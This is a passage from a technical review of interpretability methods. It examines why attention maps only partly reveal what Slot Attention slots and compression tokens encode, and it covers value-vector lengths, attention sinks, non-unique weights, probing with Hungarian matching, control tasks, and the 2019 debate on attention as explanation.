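An attention map plots only one of the quantities that determine a slot. *MetaSlot* (2025) writes one round of Slot Attention in a form that makes the others easy to see. If s is the old slot, aₙ its weight at position n and vₙ the value vector there, then

$$u=\frac{\sum_n a_n v_n}{\sum_n a_n},\qquad s^{\text{new}}=\mathrm{MLP}\bigl(\mathrm{GRU}(s,u)\bigr)$$

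where MLP is the small network that follows the recurrent one. The map shows the weights aₙ. The slot also depends on what the value vectors contain, how long they are, the division by the total weight, the old slot, and whatever the two networks add. Compression tokens in language models work differently in detail, but a plot of their weights leaves out just as much.

### Encoder vectors are already mixed

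Slots don't attend to characters or pixels directly. They attend to vectors from an encoder, which has usually let the positions exchange information first. Suppose, as a simplification, that the encoder vector hᵢ is a mixture of the original inputs xⱼ in fixed shares mᵢⱼ. A slot whose weights sum to one then receives

$$\sum_i a_i h_i=\sum_j\Bigl(\sum_i a_i m_{ij}\Bigr)x_j$$

The bracket gives the slot's actual share of input j, while the map shows only aⱼ. In the word "cat", for example, the vector at "c" might be 70% "c" and 30% "a", and the vector at "a" might be 20% "c", 60% "a" and 20% "t". If a slot puts 0.9 of its weight on the first vector and 0.1 on the second, the map would put the slot's share of "a" at 10%, but the actual share is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 33%.

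Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. Real encoders don't mix in fixed shares, so the researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly each vector responds to a small change in each input token:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\partial h_i/\partial x_j\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial h_i/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

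After the first layer, a token's own input made up a median of 30.6% of its representation. By the last layer the share was 10.7%, and for 30% of the tokens some other token had a larger share. Tokens mixed mostly with their close neighbours, so the edges of a span on an attention map are probably blurrier than they appear.

The original tokens were still recoverable, though. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then looked for the nearest match in the same sentence. The nearest match was the right token 93% of the time. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so this is much easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary. A vector can evidently keep the identity of its own token while holding a lot of information about others.

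More recent work on language models supports this. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) split the vectors in GPT-2 Medium into one part that comes from the token itself and another that comes from context. The token part had a constant length of about 3.1, while the context part grew from 6.3 in an early layer to 9.7 in a late one.

In theory, one vector can identify the entire text before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token, and they found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. But two vectors can differ by too little for a decoder to use, and their method for recovering a prompt needs the vectors at every position.

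Some positions hold much more context than others, and they aren't the ones a reader would expect. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to rebuild the preceding text from a single token's vectors. This worked best with determiners (such as "the"), prepositions and punctuation, and worst with nouns and adjectives. A compression token that attends mainly to commas may therefore seem to have gathered nothing, even though commas hold a lot of information about the preceding text.

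Image encoders can have similar positions. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, examined patches with unusually long vectors, which in several models tend to lie in areas where neighbouring patches look alike. They trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors from DINOv2-G, the largest encoder in a widely used family:

| Prediction from one patch vector | Ordinary patch | Patch with an unusually long vector |
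| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the patch is in the image | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| What kind of thing the whole image shows | 50.0% | 68.3% |

A slot that attends to an empty piece of sky may thus receive information about the whole photograph, but this depends on the encoder. In DINOv2-S, the smallest of the family, the two kinds of patch were almost equally good for classifying the image (55.6% and 57.0%). In another encoder, PVT-b2, the patches with long vectors were worse for classification.

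Competition between slots can't separate things that are already mixed in one position's vector. *When Attention Collapses* points out that slots compete for positions, not for the separate things within them. If one vector describes both a dog and the sand beneath it, a slot with a weight of 0.3 at that position gets both, each scaled by 0.3.

A vector doesn't always store what it has attended to. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B to repeat a name from its prompt. When they stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, the model often failed to copy it exactly, for example answering "George" for "Orwell". Yet most of the surrounding words didn't store the name. In two of the five prompt formats, cutting their attention to the name also weakened the answer position's attention to it, and restoring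 the answer position's attention repaired almost all the answers. The words had apparently helped to direct later attention. A few did store enough to recover the name, but only if they were both true of the person and closely associated with them, as "a physicist" is for Einstein.

### A blank-looking slot can get a full-size update

When slots compete, a slot's total weight over all positions can be tiny, but the weighted mean divides by that total. Suppose that there are two positions and two slots:

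| Position | Weight, slot A | Weight, slot B | After division, A | After division, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

On the map, slot A covers everything and slot B looks blank. But if the value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), slot A receives (0.50, 0.50) and slot B receives (0.33, 0.67), a slightly longer vector. Multiplying all of slot B's weights by ten, or by a tenth, wouldn't change its update.

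Locatello and colleagues used a weighted mean instead of a weighted sum because it made the module more stable. They also add a small offset to every weight before dividing by their sum. If a slot's weights are all far smaller than the offset, the slot receives something close to the unweighted average of the whole image.

The weighted mean loses information that a weighted sum would keep. If every value vector ends in 1, the last entry of the weighted sum is the slot's total weight, and dividing the sum by that total gives the mean. The last entry of the mean is 1 whatever the total was. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024) makes the general point that weighted-mean updates can be recovered from weighted-sum updates. The paper also compares Slot Attention with a standard method for fitting clusters to data. For the weighted sum, a general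 formula links the two for any number of slots, and the paper proves that no such formula can exist for the weighted mean.

This matters most in video, where an object can disappear behind another while its slot carries on. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, argue that the hidden object's slot then has weak weights everywhere, the division amplifies them, and the slot starts to absorb parts of other objects. In their illustration, a slot with raw weights of about 0.05 ends up with 0.128 after division, not far below the dominant slot's 0.194. Their remedy multiplies the divided weight āₙ by a power of the original one:

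$$\tilde a_n=\bar a_n\,(a_n)^{\alpha}$$

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary Slot Attention. With their preferred value of 0.5, slot B in the example above receives (0.03, 0.09) and slot A receives (0.50, 0.49), so the slot that looks blank does receive little.

The amplification follows from arithmetic, but how much harm it does is less certain. On MOVi-C, a set of rendered videos, adding the correction to a model with ordinary slots raised ARI for the whole picture from 53.3 to 71.2 but lowered ARI for the foreground from 65.5 to 57.6. The whole-picture score is noisy, with a standard deviation of 9.1 over three training runs of the full model. On the harder MOVi-D, the score was 37.7 without the correction, 35.8 with α set to 0.3, and 48.7 with α set to 0.5.

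Turning the map into a mask hides weak weights even more. Ouyang and colleagues measure the share of a slot's total weight that lies inside its own mask. In the earlier example of three positions and two slots, slot B's mask covers only position 3, so 42% of its mean comes from positions in slot A's mask. In the two-position example, slot B's mask is empty, so its share is zero, but it still gets a full-size update. Plotting the weights after division, with each slot's total beside them, would avoid this mistake.

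### A large weight on a short vector adds little

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of an attention head as

$$y=\sum_i a_i f(x_i)$$

where f(xᵢ) is the value vector after the head's final linear map. The contribution of source i therefore has length aᵢ‖f(xᵢ)‖, and the map shows only the first factor. Here are invented numbers for a decoder that consults three slots:

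| Slot | Weight | Length of f(x) | Length of contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Slot 1 dominates the map, but slot 2 contributes almost three times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in BERT. The model gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, but the vectors it gets from that marker are short. Across nearly 35 million of these vectors, the correlation between weight and length was −0.69. For ordinary tokens it was −0.06, so in BERT the weights are most misleading for markers and punctuation. In a German-to-English translation model, vector lengths matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did. This test is closer to a decoder-side map because the decoder was attending to the encoder's vectors.

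Length is also an imperfect measure, because two long contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a short one may carry the only detail that the next layer uses.

Large weights on short vectors are common in current language models. Many heads attend heavily to the first token, regardless of what that token is, and researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value are both much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still gets a high score because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

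Sinks are useful because softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains with the triangle inequality why a short value vector makes a good place:

$$\Bigl\lVert\sum_i a_i v_i\Bigr\rVert\le\sum_i a_i\lVert v_i\rVert$$

If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink whose value has length 0.1, and the rest on values of length 1, its output can't be longer than 0.19. The layer adds this output to the vector it already has, so that vector barely changes. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that models use sinks in this way to keep tokens from mixing too much.

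A sink may have a small effect of its own, because its value vector tends to point slightly away from the others. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) found this tendency in a comparison of five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, although the sink's value vector was typically only 0.05 to 0.30 times the usual length.

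A shared sink at the start of the text could make compression tokens look falsely similar, as described in the previous section. Comparing their attention maps without the sink, or weighting each position's attention by the length of its value vector, would show whether the tokens' attention overlaps anywhere else.

Some image models now include sinks on purpose. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (Nguyen, Takida and colleagues, 2026) gives the decoder 77 *register slots* alongside the ordinary ones. These take a substantial part of the decoder's attention, but they can't contain anything about the picture because they are the same vectors for every image. The researchers added them because an earlier model, Stable-LSD, could rebuild a scene from all its slots together but couldn't produce a sensible picture from any single slot. The researchers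 think that output positions with no good match had been spreading their attention arbitrarily, which mixed features of several objects into one slot.

### Different weights can produce the same slot

Suppose that a head has weights a₁ to aₙ and that we change each one by an amount tᵢ. The output stays the same, and the new weights are still valid attention weights, if

$$\sum_i t_i v_i=0,\qquad \sum_i t_i=0,\qquad a_i+t_i\ge 0$$

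When the first two conditions have a nonzero solution, the value vectors are *affinely dependent*, which means that one of them is a linear combination of the others with coefficients that sum to one (some may be negative). The third condition is easy to meet because softmax weights are all positive, so we can shrink the changes until no weight falls below zero.

If each value has d entries, the first condition gives d equations and the second gives one more, in n unknowns. When n is greater than d + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, so a solution always exists and the weights can't be unique.

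The smallest example has three values with a single entry each, 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1, although the first map would be brightest in the middle and the second would be brightest at both ends.

For a decoder that reads 64 slots through one head with values of width 128 or more, the limit is at least 129 slots, so the weights can be unique. They aren't always unique, because if two slots supply identical values, the decoder can shift weight from one to the other without changing the output. The limit also depends on the width of each head, so splitting 128 dimensions among four heads lowers it to 33, which is too few for 64 slots. On the encoder side, a grid of 14 by 14 patches needs values of width 195 or more.

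Long contexts always exceed the limit. If a head of width 128 attends to 4,000 tokens, the weights could change in at least 3,871 independent directions without changing the output. Even with ICAE's 512 text tokens, there would be at least 383 such directions.

Brunner and colleagues, who proved this result for Transformers, suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect and call the rest *effective attention*. In the small example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). In BERT, whose heads have width 64, effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer. The middle layers' peak on the separator marker disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths.

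Effective attention is harder to read as a map because its weights no longer sum to one and some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that gives nonnegative weights that sum to one.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) challenges the proof's relevance by pointing out that the proof lets the weights take any values, whereas a model has to compute them from queries and keys. A query with few entries can adjust the scores in only a few independent ways, so the model may never be able to produce many of the alternative weights.

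The map correctly shows the weights the model computed, but the proof means we can't infer from it which positions were needed to produce the slot's value. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, the middle position is bright, yet the model could get the same result without it by giving 0.5 to each end. Whether a trained model's answers survive such changes is a separate question, which researchers test by deliberately altering the weights.

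### Starting vectors and update layers add content of their own

The recurrent network in Slot Attention doesn't replace the old slot with the new mean. In a standard GRU, each entry of the slot follows

$$s^{\text{new}}=(1-z)\,s+z\,c$$

where c is a candidate computed from the old slot and the mean, and z is a gate between 0 and 1. If z is 0.3 for some entry in each of three rounds, then 0.7³, or about a third, of the starting value is still there at the end. With z at 0.9 it would be a thousandth.

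In the original module, the starting vectors are drawn at random, so what remains of them is mostly noise. When each slot has its own learned starting vector, as in the character model, what remains can be informative. A slot that usually covers the end of the line might contain features typical of line endings before it attends to anything. The same could happen with ICAE's compression tokens. These features can't record the content of a particular text, but they can make a slot appear to encode information about it.

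The small network after the GRU can also create features that weren't in any of the value vectors. Suppose one entry of the slot measures "red" and another "round", each either 0 or 1. A unit that computes max(0, red + round − 1) is active only when both are 1. If the redness came from one patch and the roundness from another, the slot has a feature for "red and round" that neither patch had, and no weight on the map corresponds to it.

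Video models add a memory of earlier frames. In the model by Tran and colleagues, each slot has a *local state*, which describes the object in the current frame, and an *identity state*, which is meant to track which object it is. The identity state never attends to the image. A GRU updates it from the local state, so it can hold information from many frames back. The model forms the query for the next frame by adding the identity state to the output of another module, which has its own attention weights over that frame. A map of the slot weights shows neither the identity state nor the other module's weights.

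The identity state nevertheless contains a good deal of information about the object. Tran and colleagues trained a small classifier to name the object from the frozen states, and it was right 24.2% of the time with the identity state and 28.4% with the local state. In one of their videos, a bear disappears completely behind a waterfall, and the model gives it the same slot when it reappears. While the bear is hidden, no patch in the frame shows it, so anything the slot holds about its appearance must come from earlier frames.

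## Can probing classifiers confirm what a slot encodes?

Probing classifiers can confirm that a model's slots contain information about known units, such as words or morphemes. They can confirm an interpretation of an attention map only if the researcher uses the map to predict which slot contains which unit, and the main study of text slots didn't do that. In the same study, vectors taken at regular intervals, with no learned boundaries, scored almost as well as the slots.

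In the doctoral thesis *Discovering meaningful units from text sequences*, Behjati (2024) used probes to compare the character model's slots with units that linguists and engineers already use. Behjati chose probes because the bands in the model's attention maps fade into each other, and simple rules for cutting them into segments worked badly.

### Forward and reverse probing

A *forward probe* predicts a known unit from a slot. Behjati froze the model and trained a small two-layer network to predict one unit from a fixed list, given a single slot vector. The model has 64 slots and most sentences have far fewer units, so the list includes an "empty" label for the leftover slots.

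The slots come in no particular order, so Hungarian matching has to pair them with the units. It looks for the one-to-one pairing π with the lowest total prediction loss:

$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{j}\ell\bigl(f(m_{\pi(j)}),\,y_j\bigr)$$

Here f is the probe, m is a slot vector, yⱼ is the j-th unit (or "empty") and ℓ is the loss for one prediction. Behjati used this matching to both train and test the probe.

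A *reverse probe* starts from the unit. Given "ing", it predicts the vector of the slot that the forward probe paired with "ing". That vector varies from sentence to sentence, so the reverse probe predicts a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the vector's 128 entries. Its score is the negative logarithm of the density at the actual vector:

$$-\log p(m\mid u)=\sum_{i=1}^{128}\left[\frac{(m_i-\mu_i(u))^2}{2\,\sigma_i(u)^2}+\log\sigma_i(u)\right]+\text{constant}$$

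Lower is better, and the score can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

A slot can do well on either probe alone without corresponding to a single unit. If one slot stored a whole sentence, a forward probe could find "ing" in it, but a reverse probe couldn't predict the slot's vector from "ing", because the vector also depends on the rest of the sentence. If a slot had the same vector for every text, the reverse probe would predict it perfectly, but the forward probe couldn't use it to tell which units a text contains. A slot does well on both only if it contains the information in the unit and little else, which is what Behjati means by the same level of abstraction.

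Behjati's results show this trade-off. When the number of open slots in the English model dropped from about 43 to about 16, the forward probe's F1 score for subword units fell from 0.86 to 0.77, but the reverse score improved from −59 to −204. More slots give the matching more chances to find each unit, but each unit then predicts its slot less well. A comparison of two models is therefore fair only if they have similar numbers of vectors or are tested across a range of numbers.

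### Trained slots against a fixed stride

Behjati compared the slots with two baselines. One was the same slot model before training. The other, the *stride model*, has no slots. It keeps every sixth vector from the encoder regardless of content, shrinks each one to the size of a slot, and learns to rebuild the text from these vectors alone.

In the English results below, the subword units come from byte-pair encoding, which builds units by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. The morphemes come from an annotated word list or, for words not on the list, from a program called Morfessor.

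| Target | Vectors | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reverse score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subword units | Untrained slots | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −47.1 |
| Subword units | Fixed stride | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.76 | −105.1 |
| Subword units | Trained slots | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.78 | −150.1 |
| Morphemes | Untrained slots | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.19 | −50.3 |
| Morphemes | Fixed stride | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.74 | −116.0 |
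| Morphemes | Trained slots | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 | −123.7 |

Training makes a large difference to F1, but learned slots score only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a fixed stride. Behjati ran each experiment once, because repeating them would have taken too much computing time, so some of these small gaps could be due to chance.

Results are similar in the other languages. Across 14 comparisons in six languages, some of which use Morfessor's units as the target, the slots had the higher F1 in ten, the stride model had the higher F1 in three, and one was a tie. The largest gap was 0.07. On both probes together, the slots did better in six comparisons.

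The stride model did better than the slots on both probes only for Finnish subword units, with an F1 of 0.74 against 0.71 and a reverse score of −123.7 against −104.7. For Finnish Morfessor units, the slots had the higher F1, 0.63 against 0.57, but the stride model still had the better reverse score. One might expect learned boundaries to help most in Finnish, because it strings many morphemes together within a word.

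A high F1 therefore requires neither learned boundaries nor a meaningful attention map. Behjati also plotted the decoder's attention over the stride vectors. The bands were mostly of equal length, overlapped a good deal at larger strides, and didn't correspond to meaningful units. These vectors probably still do well because the encoder has already mixed information from neighbouring characters, so a vector from the middle of a word can hold information about the whole word.

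The thesis has somewhat better evidence for the slots elsewhere. With about 16 slots open, the slot model has an F1 of 0.77, close to the stride model's 0.76 in the table, and a much better reverse score. The slots also rebuilt unseen English text with about a fifth of the stride model's error. When Behjati varied the number of vectors, the slots were clearly better than the stride model in about half of the 14 comparisons and clearly worse in none.

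I would put less weight on the reverse scores than on the rest, because they depend on the size of the vectors. Halving every entry of a 128-entry vector halves the spread of each entry, which lowers the score by 128 × ln 2, or about 89, without changing what the vector encodes. Shrinking the vectors by 30% would produce a gap of 45, which is the gap between slots and stride vectors on English subword units. The slot model's gates can shrink vectors this way, since a half-open gate multiplies a slot by 0.5, but the stride model has no gates. Rescaling both sets of vectors to the same overall spread before probing would remove the problem.

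### What the "empty" labels do to precision

About 66% of the labels in the probe's training data were "empty". A probe that always predicted "empty" would be right about two-thirds of the time, so Behjati reported precision and recall on the real units instead of accuracy.

The imbalance still affects these scores. A probe trained mostly on "empty" labels learns to predict "empty" unless the evidence for a unit is strong, which raises precision and lowers recall. For English subword units, precision was 0.96, but the probe missed about a third of the units. In one German sentence, it recovered common words such as "wurde" and "spieler" but left gaps in "turniers" and "gewählt".

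Even the untrained slots have a precision of 0.74. Each slot has its own starting value, so the probe can tell which slot an untrained vector came from and can learn one fixed guess per slot. Suppose it always guesses "the" for one slot, a comma for another, a full stop for a third and "empty" for the other 61. If a sentence has 22 units, including "the" and a full stop but no comma, the matching pairs two of the three guesses with correct units. Precision is then 0.67 and recall is 0.09, close to the untrained model's scores, although the probe has used no information about the sentence.

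*Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* describes the same weakness in tests on images. If a probe's guesses are uninformed but varied, matching may still pair most of them with objects that fit well enough.

### The matching never consults the map

Because the matching minimises prediction loss, a forward probe can get a perfect score while every label read off the map is wrong. Take the invented map for "walking", where slot 1 had the high weights over "walk" and slot 2 over "ing", and suppose that the probe has these losses:

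| | Loss for "walk" | Loss for "ing" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slot 1 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Slot 2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The attention map suggests pairing slot 1 with "walk" and slot 2 with "ing", which gives a total loss of 4.2. Hungarian matching selects the opposite pairing because its total loss is only 0.3. The probe then predicts both units correctly, for an F1 of 1.

Nothing suggests that the real slots are swapped like this, but Behjati's scores would be the same if they were. The scores therefore support the claim that the set of slots contains these units, but they don't establish whether the map shows which slot contains which unit.

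A direct test would fix the pairing from the map before any probe makes a prediction:

1. For each known unit u and slot j, average the attention weights A over the characters in the unit:

$$S_{uj}=\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{i\in u}A_{ij}$$

2. Use Hungarian matching to find the pairing with the highest total S. In the "walking" map, "walk" has an average weight of 0.83 on slot 1 and "ing" has 0.89 on slot 2, so these are the pairs.
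3. Train the forward probe on these pairs and test it on new sentences, without letting it change the pairing.
4. Repeat the test with each unit paired with the neighbouring slot instead, and again with a probe that sees only the slot's number.

If the score stays close to 0.78 and the neighbouring slots score much lower, the map correctly shows where each unit is. If the neighbouring slots score as high, the information is spread over several slots, and a label on any one of them is misleading. The probe that sees only the slot's number is needed because these slots have preferred positions, and position alone predicts some units, such as the full stop at the end.

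*Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* ran a version of this test on images, training small probes to predict each object's properties, such as colour and shape, from its slot. It paired slots with objects either by prediction loss (*loss matching*) or by the similarity between the model's masks and the true ones (*mask matching*). The two methods gave broadly similar results, so in these simple synthetic scenes, the slot with an object's mask usually held that object's properties.

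*Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (2022) also used both methods and explains the trade-off. Loss matching starts from an untrained probe, so its early pairings are bound to be poor, and it relies on training to correct them. Mask matching avoids this problem but needs good masks, and many of the models in that study split images into too many pieces. Bad masks get in the way of measuring how much the slots contain, but a low score under mask matching is a useful result when testing whether the masks identify the right slots.

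### Testing object properties in image slots

A probe's score also needs to be compared with what guessing would achieve. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* used the best score a probe could get by giving the same answer for every image. It also trained models that compress the whole scene into a single vector. Probes usually scored lower on these models than on slot models, though not always by much, so the information was often present without any division into slots but was harder to extract.

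Singh and colleagues, who had found that a model with better masks can be worse at answering questions, criticised this kind of testing more broadly in February 2026. Simple probes need new training for every property and can't easily handle open-ended questions. Scoring masks and content separately can also fail to reveal when a model describes an object well but puts its mask in the wrong place, or when it answers from the wrong slot.

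Their combined score, which they call *attribution-aware grounded accuracy* (AwGA), penalises both:

$$\mathrm{AwGA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i=y_i)\cdot \mathrm{mIoU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(A_i),\,G_i\bigr)$$

For each of N questions, the first factor is 1 if the language model's answer ŷ is correct and 0 otherwise. The second is the overlap between the true masks G and the masks A of the K slots with the largest gradients, where K is the number of objects the question involves. An older measure, grounded accuracy, also multiplies correctness by overlap but doesn't check which slots the answer came from.

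These are the percentages for four of the models, with the smaller of two language models. mFRESA is Singh and colleagues' own model, which learns to reconstruct several kinds of image features at once:

| Model | Mask overlap | Accuracy | Grounded accuracy | AwGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOSAURv2 | 47.99 | 66.27 | 32.40 | 11.92 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 59.09 | 61.05 | 33.94 | 13.25 |
| SPOT | 53.76 | 64.08 | 38.45 | 12.81 |
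| mFRESA | 56.92 | 67.58 | 39.20 | 13.91 |

Even the best model's score falls from 39.20 to 13.91 when the measure accounts for which slots influenced the answer. The slots with the right masks often don't seem to be the ones the language model relied on most.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret, though. These models use seven slots, so picking one at random would find the right one about one time in seven, which would give mFRESA a score of roughly 5.6 on questions about a single object. The score also depends on how influence is measured. mFRESA's AwGA was 9.48 with a different gradient method, although the ranking of the models stayed fairly similar. And a gradient measures how the answer responds to a tiny change in a slot, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

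Using a language model as the probe also has a drawback, because it may answer correctly without using the image. On yes/no questions about hypothetical changes to a picture, the smaller language model scored 71.4% with random noise in place of the image, which was higher than its score with any of the real image encoders.

*LINSLOT* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs no trained probe. It takes two images that are identical except for one property of one object, such as the colour of a cube, which is red in the first and blue in the second. Subtracting the cube's slot in the first image from its slot in the second gives a vector for the change from red to blue. The test then repeats this with a different object, such as a cylinder, in another pair of images. If slots encode colour consistently, the two vectors should point in the same direction.

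They measured this with cosine similarity, where 0 means that the vectors are at right angles:

| Dataset | Model | Same change | Different changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR-Easy | Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Hard | Slot Attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Tex | SlotDiffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C | CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

In the three CLEVR datasets, which contain simple rendered objects, the same change produced clearly similar vectors. The changes also took up few dimensions. On CLEVR-Easy, colour changes had an effective dimension of about 5 in 64-entry slots. The similarity was much weaker on MOVi-C, whose objects and backgrounds are more realistic. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to slots that cover only part of an object or several objects.

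Their own model, LinSlot, goes on to divide each slot into blocks, with the aim of storing one property per block. They scored the blocks on *disentanglement* (whether each block holds only one property), *completeness* (whether each property is in only one block) and *informativeness* (how well the blocks predict the properties). One experiment removed two special steps from the training:

| Training | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness | FG-ARI |
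| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Without the two steps | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Without the two steps, the masks were slightly better and the properties almost as easy to predict, but the blocks mixed the properties much more. Neither a mask score nor an ordinary probe score would have revealed the difference.

### What control tasks add

A powerful probe can learn a task that the model itself never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a vector preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. This matters for the character model because its decoder can rebuild the text almost perfectly from all the slots together.

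Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a *control task*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. The labels have no pattern, so the probe can only memorise which word has which label. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task the probe's *selectivity*. These are their results for predicting parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model:

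| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the largest can memorise random labels almost as accurately. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors represent them in an easily extracted form.

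Control tasks would suit image slots. Each object in CLEVR-Easy has one of eight colours and one of three shapes, so a researcher could give each of the 24 combinations a random label. If a probe predicted these labels as accurately as it predicted colour, its accuracy on colour would show little about how the slot represents colour.

These controls fit the character model less well because its forward probe already has to name the unit itself. Replacing each unit's name with a random number would leave the task exactly as hard. A more useful control would score the probe's predictions against the units of a different sentence of similar length. That would show how much of the F1 comes from common units and flexible matching.

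*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity as a standard because it penalises memorisation, and knowing a language includes memorising its words. It argues for more complex probes, because a weak probe may miss what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random labels. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the other experiments pointed the opposite way. The random labels depend on the word's identity, which the model's vectors contain, so the vectors may contribute to that score.

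Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present in a slot. Suppose a slot has two entries, one for shape and one for colour, and the decoder multiplies the colour entry by zero. A linear probe could predict the colour perfectly, yet changing that entry would never change the output. The probe's training doesn't involve the decoder, so its score would be the same if the decoder did use the colour. Gandhi and colleagues could tell whether the decoder used colour because they also changed the slots. When they added the vector for a change of colour to another object's slot, that object changed colour in the decoded picture.

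## Do attention weights explain a model's output?

In most models, attention weights only partly explain the output. They explain more when researchers design the model so that its output is a simple attention-weighted sum, but even then the sum doesn't show what each slot means.

A decoder-side map may not show what the output depended on. Three papers from 2019 debated whether attention weights can show this. They mostly studied small text classifiers, which turn each word into a vector with a recurrent network, take one attention-weighted average of the vectors, and classify the text from that average. Those models are now outdated and had no slots, but the tests still work on newer models.

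### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions that attention weights should meet. The first was that weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used gradients and *leave-one-out*, which measures how much the output changes when a word is removed. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of words that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D):

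$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Suppose attention ranks the words of "the film was dull" as film, dull, was, the, and leave-one-out ranks them as dull, was, film, the. The rankings agree on the order of four word pairs and disagree on two, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Jain and Wallace found no consistently strong agreement between the weights and either measure, although the two measures agreed well with each other.

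The second condition was that different weights should lead to a different output. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights, and then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\sum_i\alpha_i\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i\beta_i\ln\frac{\beta_i}{m_i},\qquad m=\tfrac12(\alpha+\beta)$$

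The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 if they are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they don't overlap at all. For (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) it is 0.31. Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differed greatly from the model's own but barely changed its output, and they found many. They argued that a heat map of attention weights is a poor explanation if very different weights would have given the same answer.

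Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only the weaker claim that the weights rank the importance of the vectors being averaged, which may already be mixtures of several words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the classification layer. Without the rescaling, the average would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred during training.

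Here is an invented example with three vectors, each reduced to a single number. The model predicts "positive" if the weighted average is above zero, and with all three vectors the average is 0.40:

| Vector | Weight | Value | Average without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.00 |

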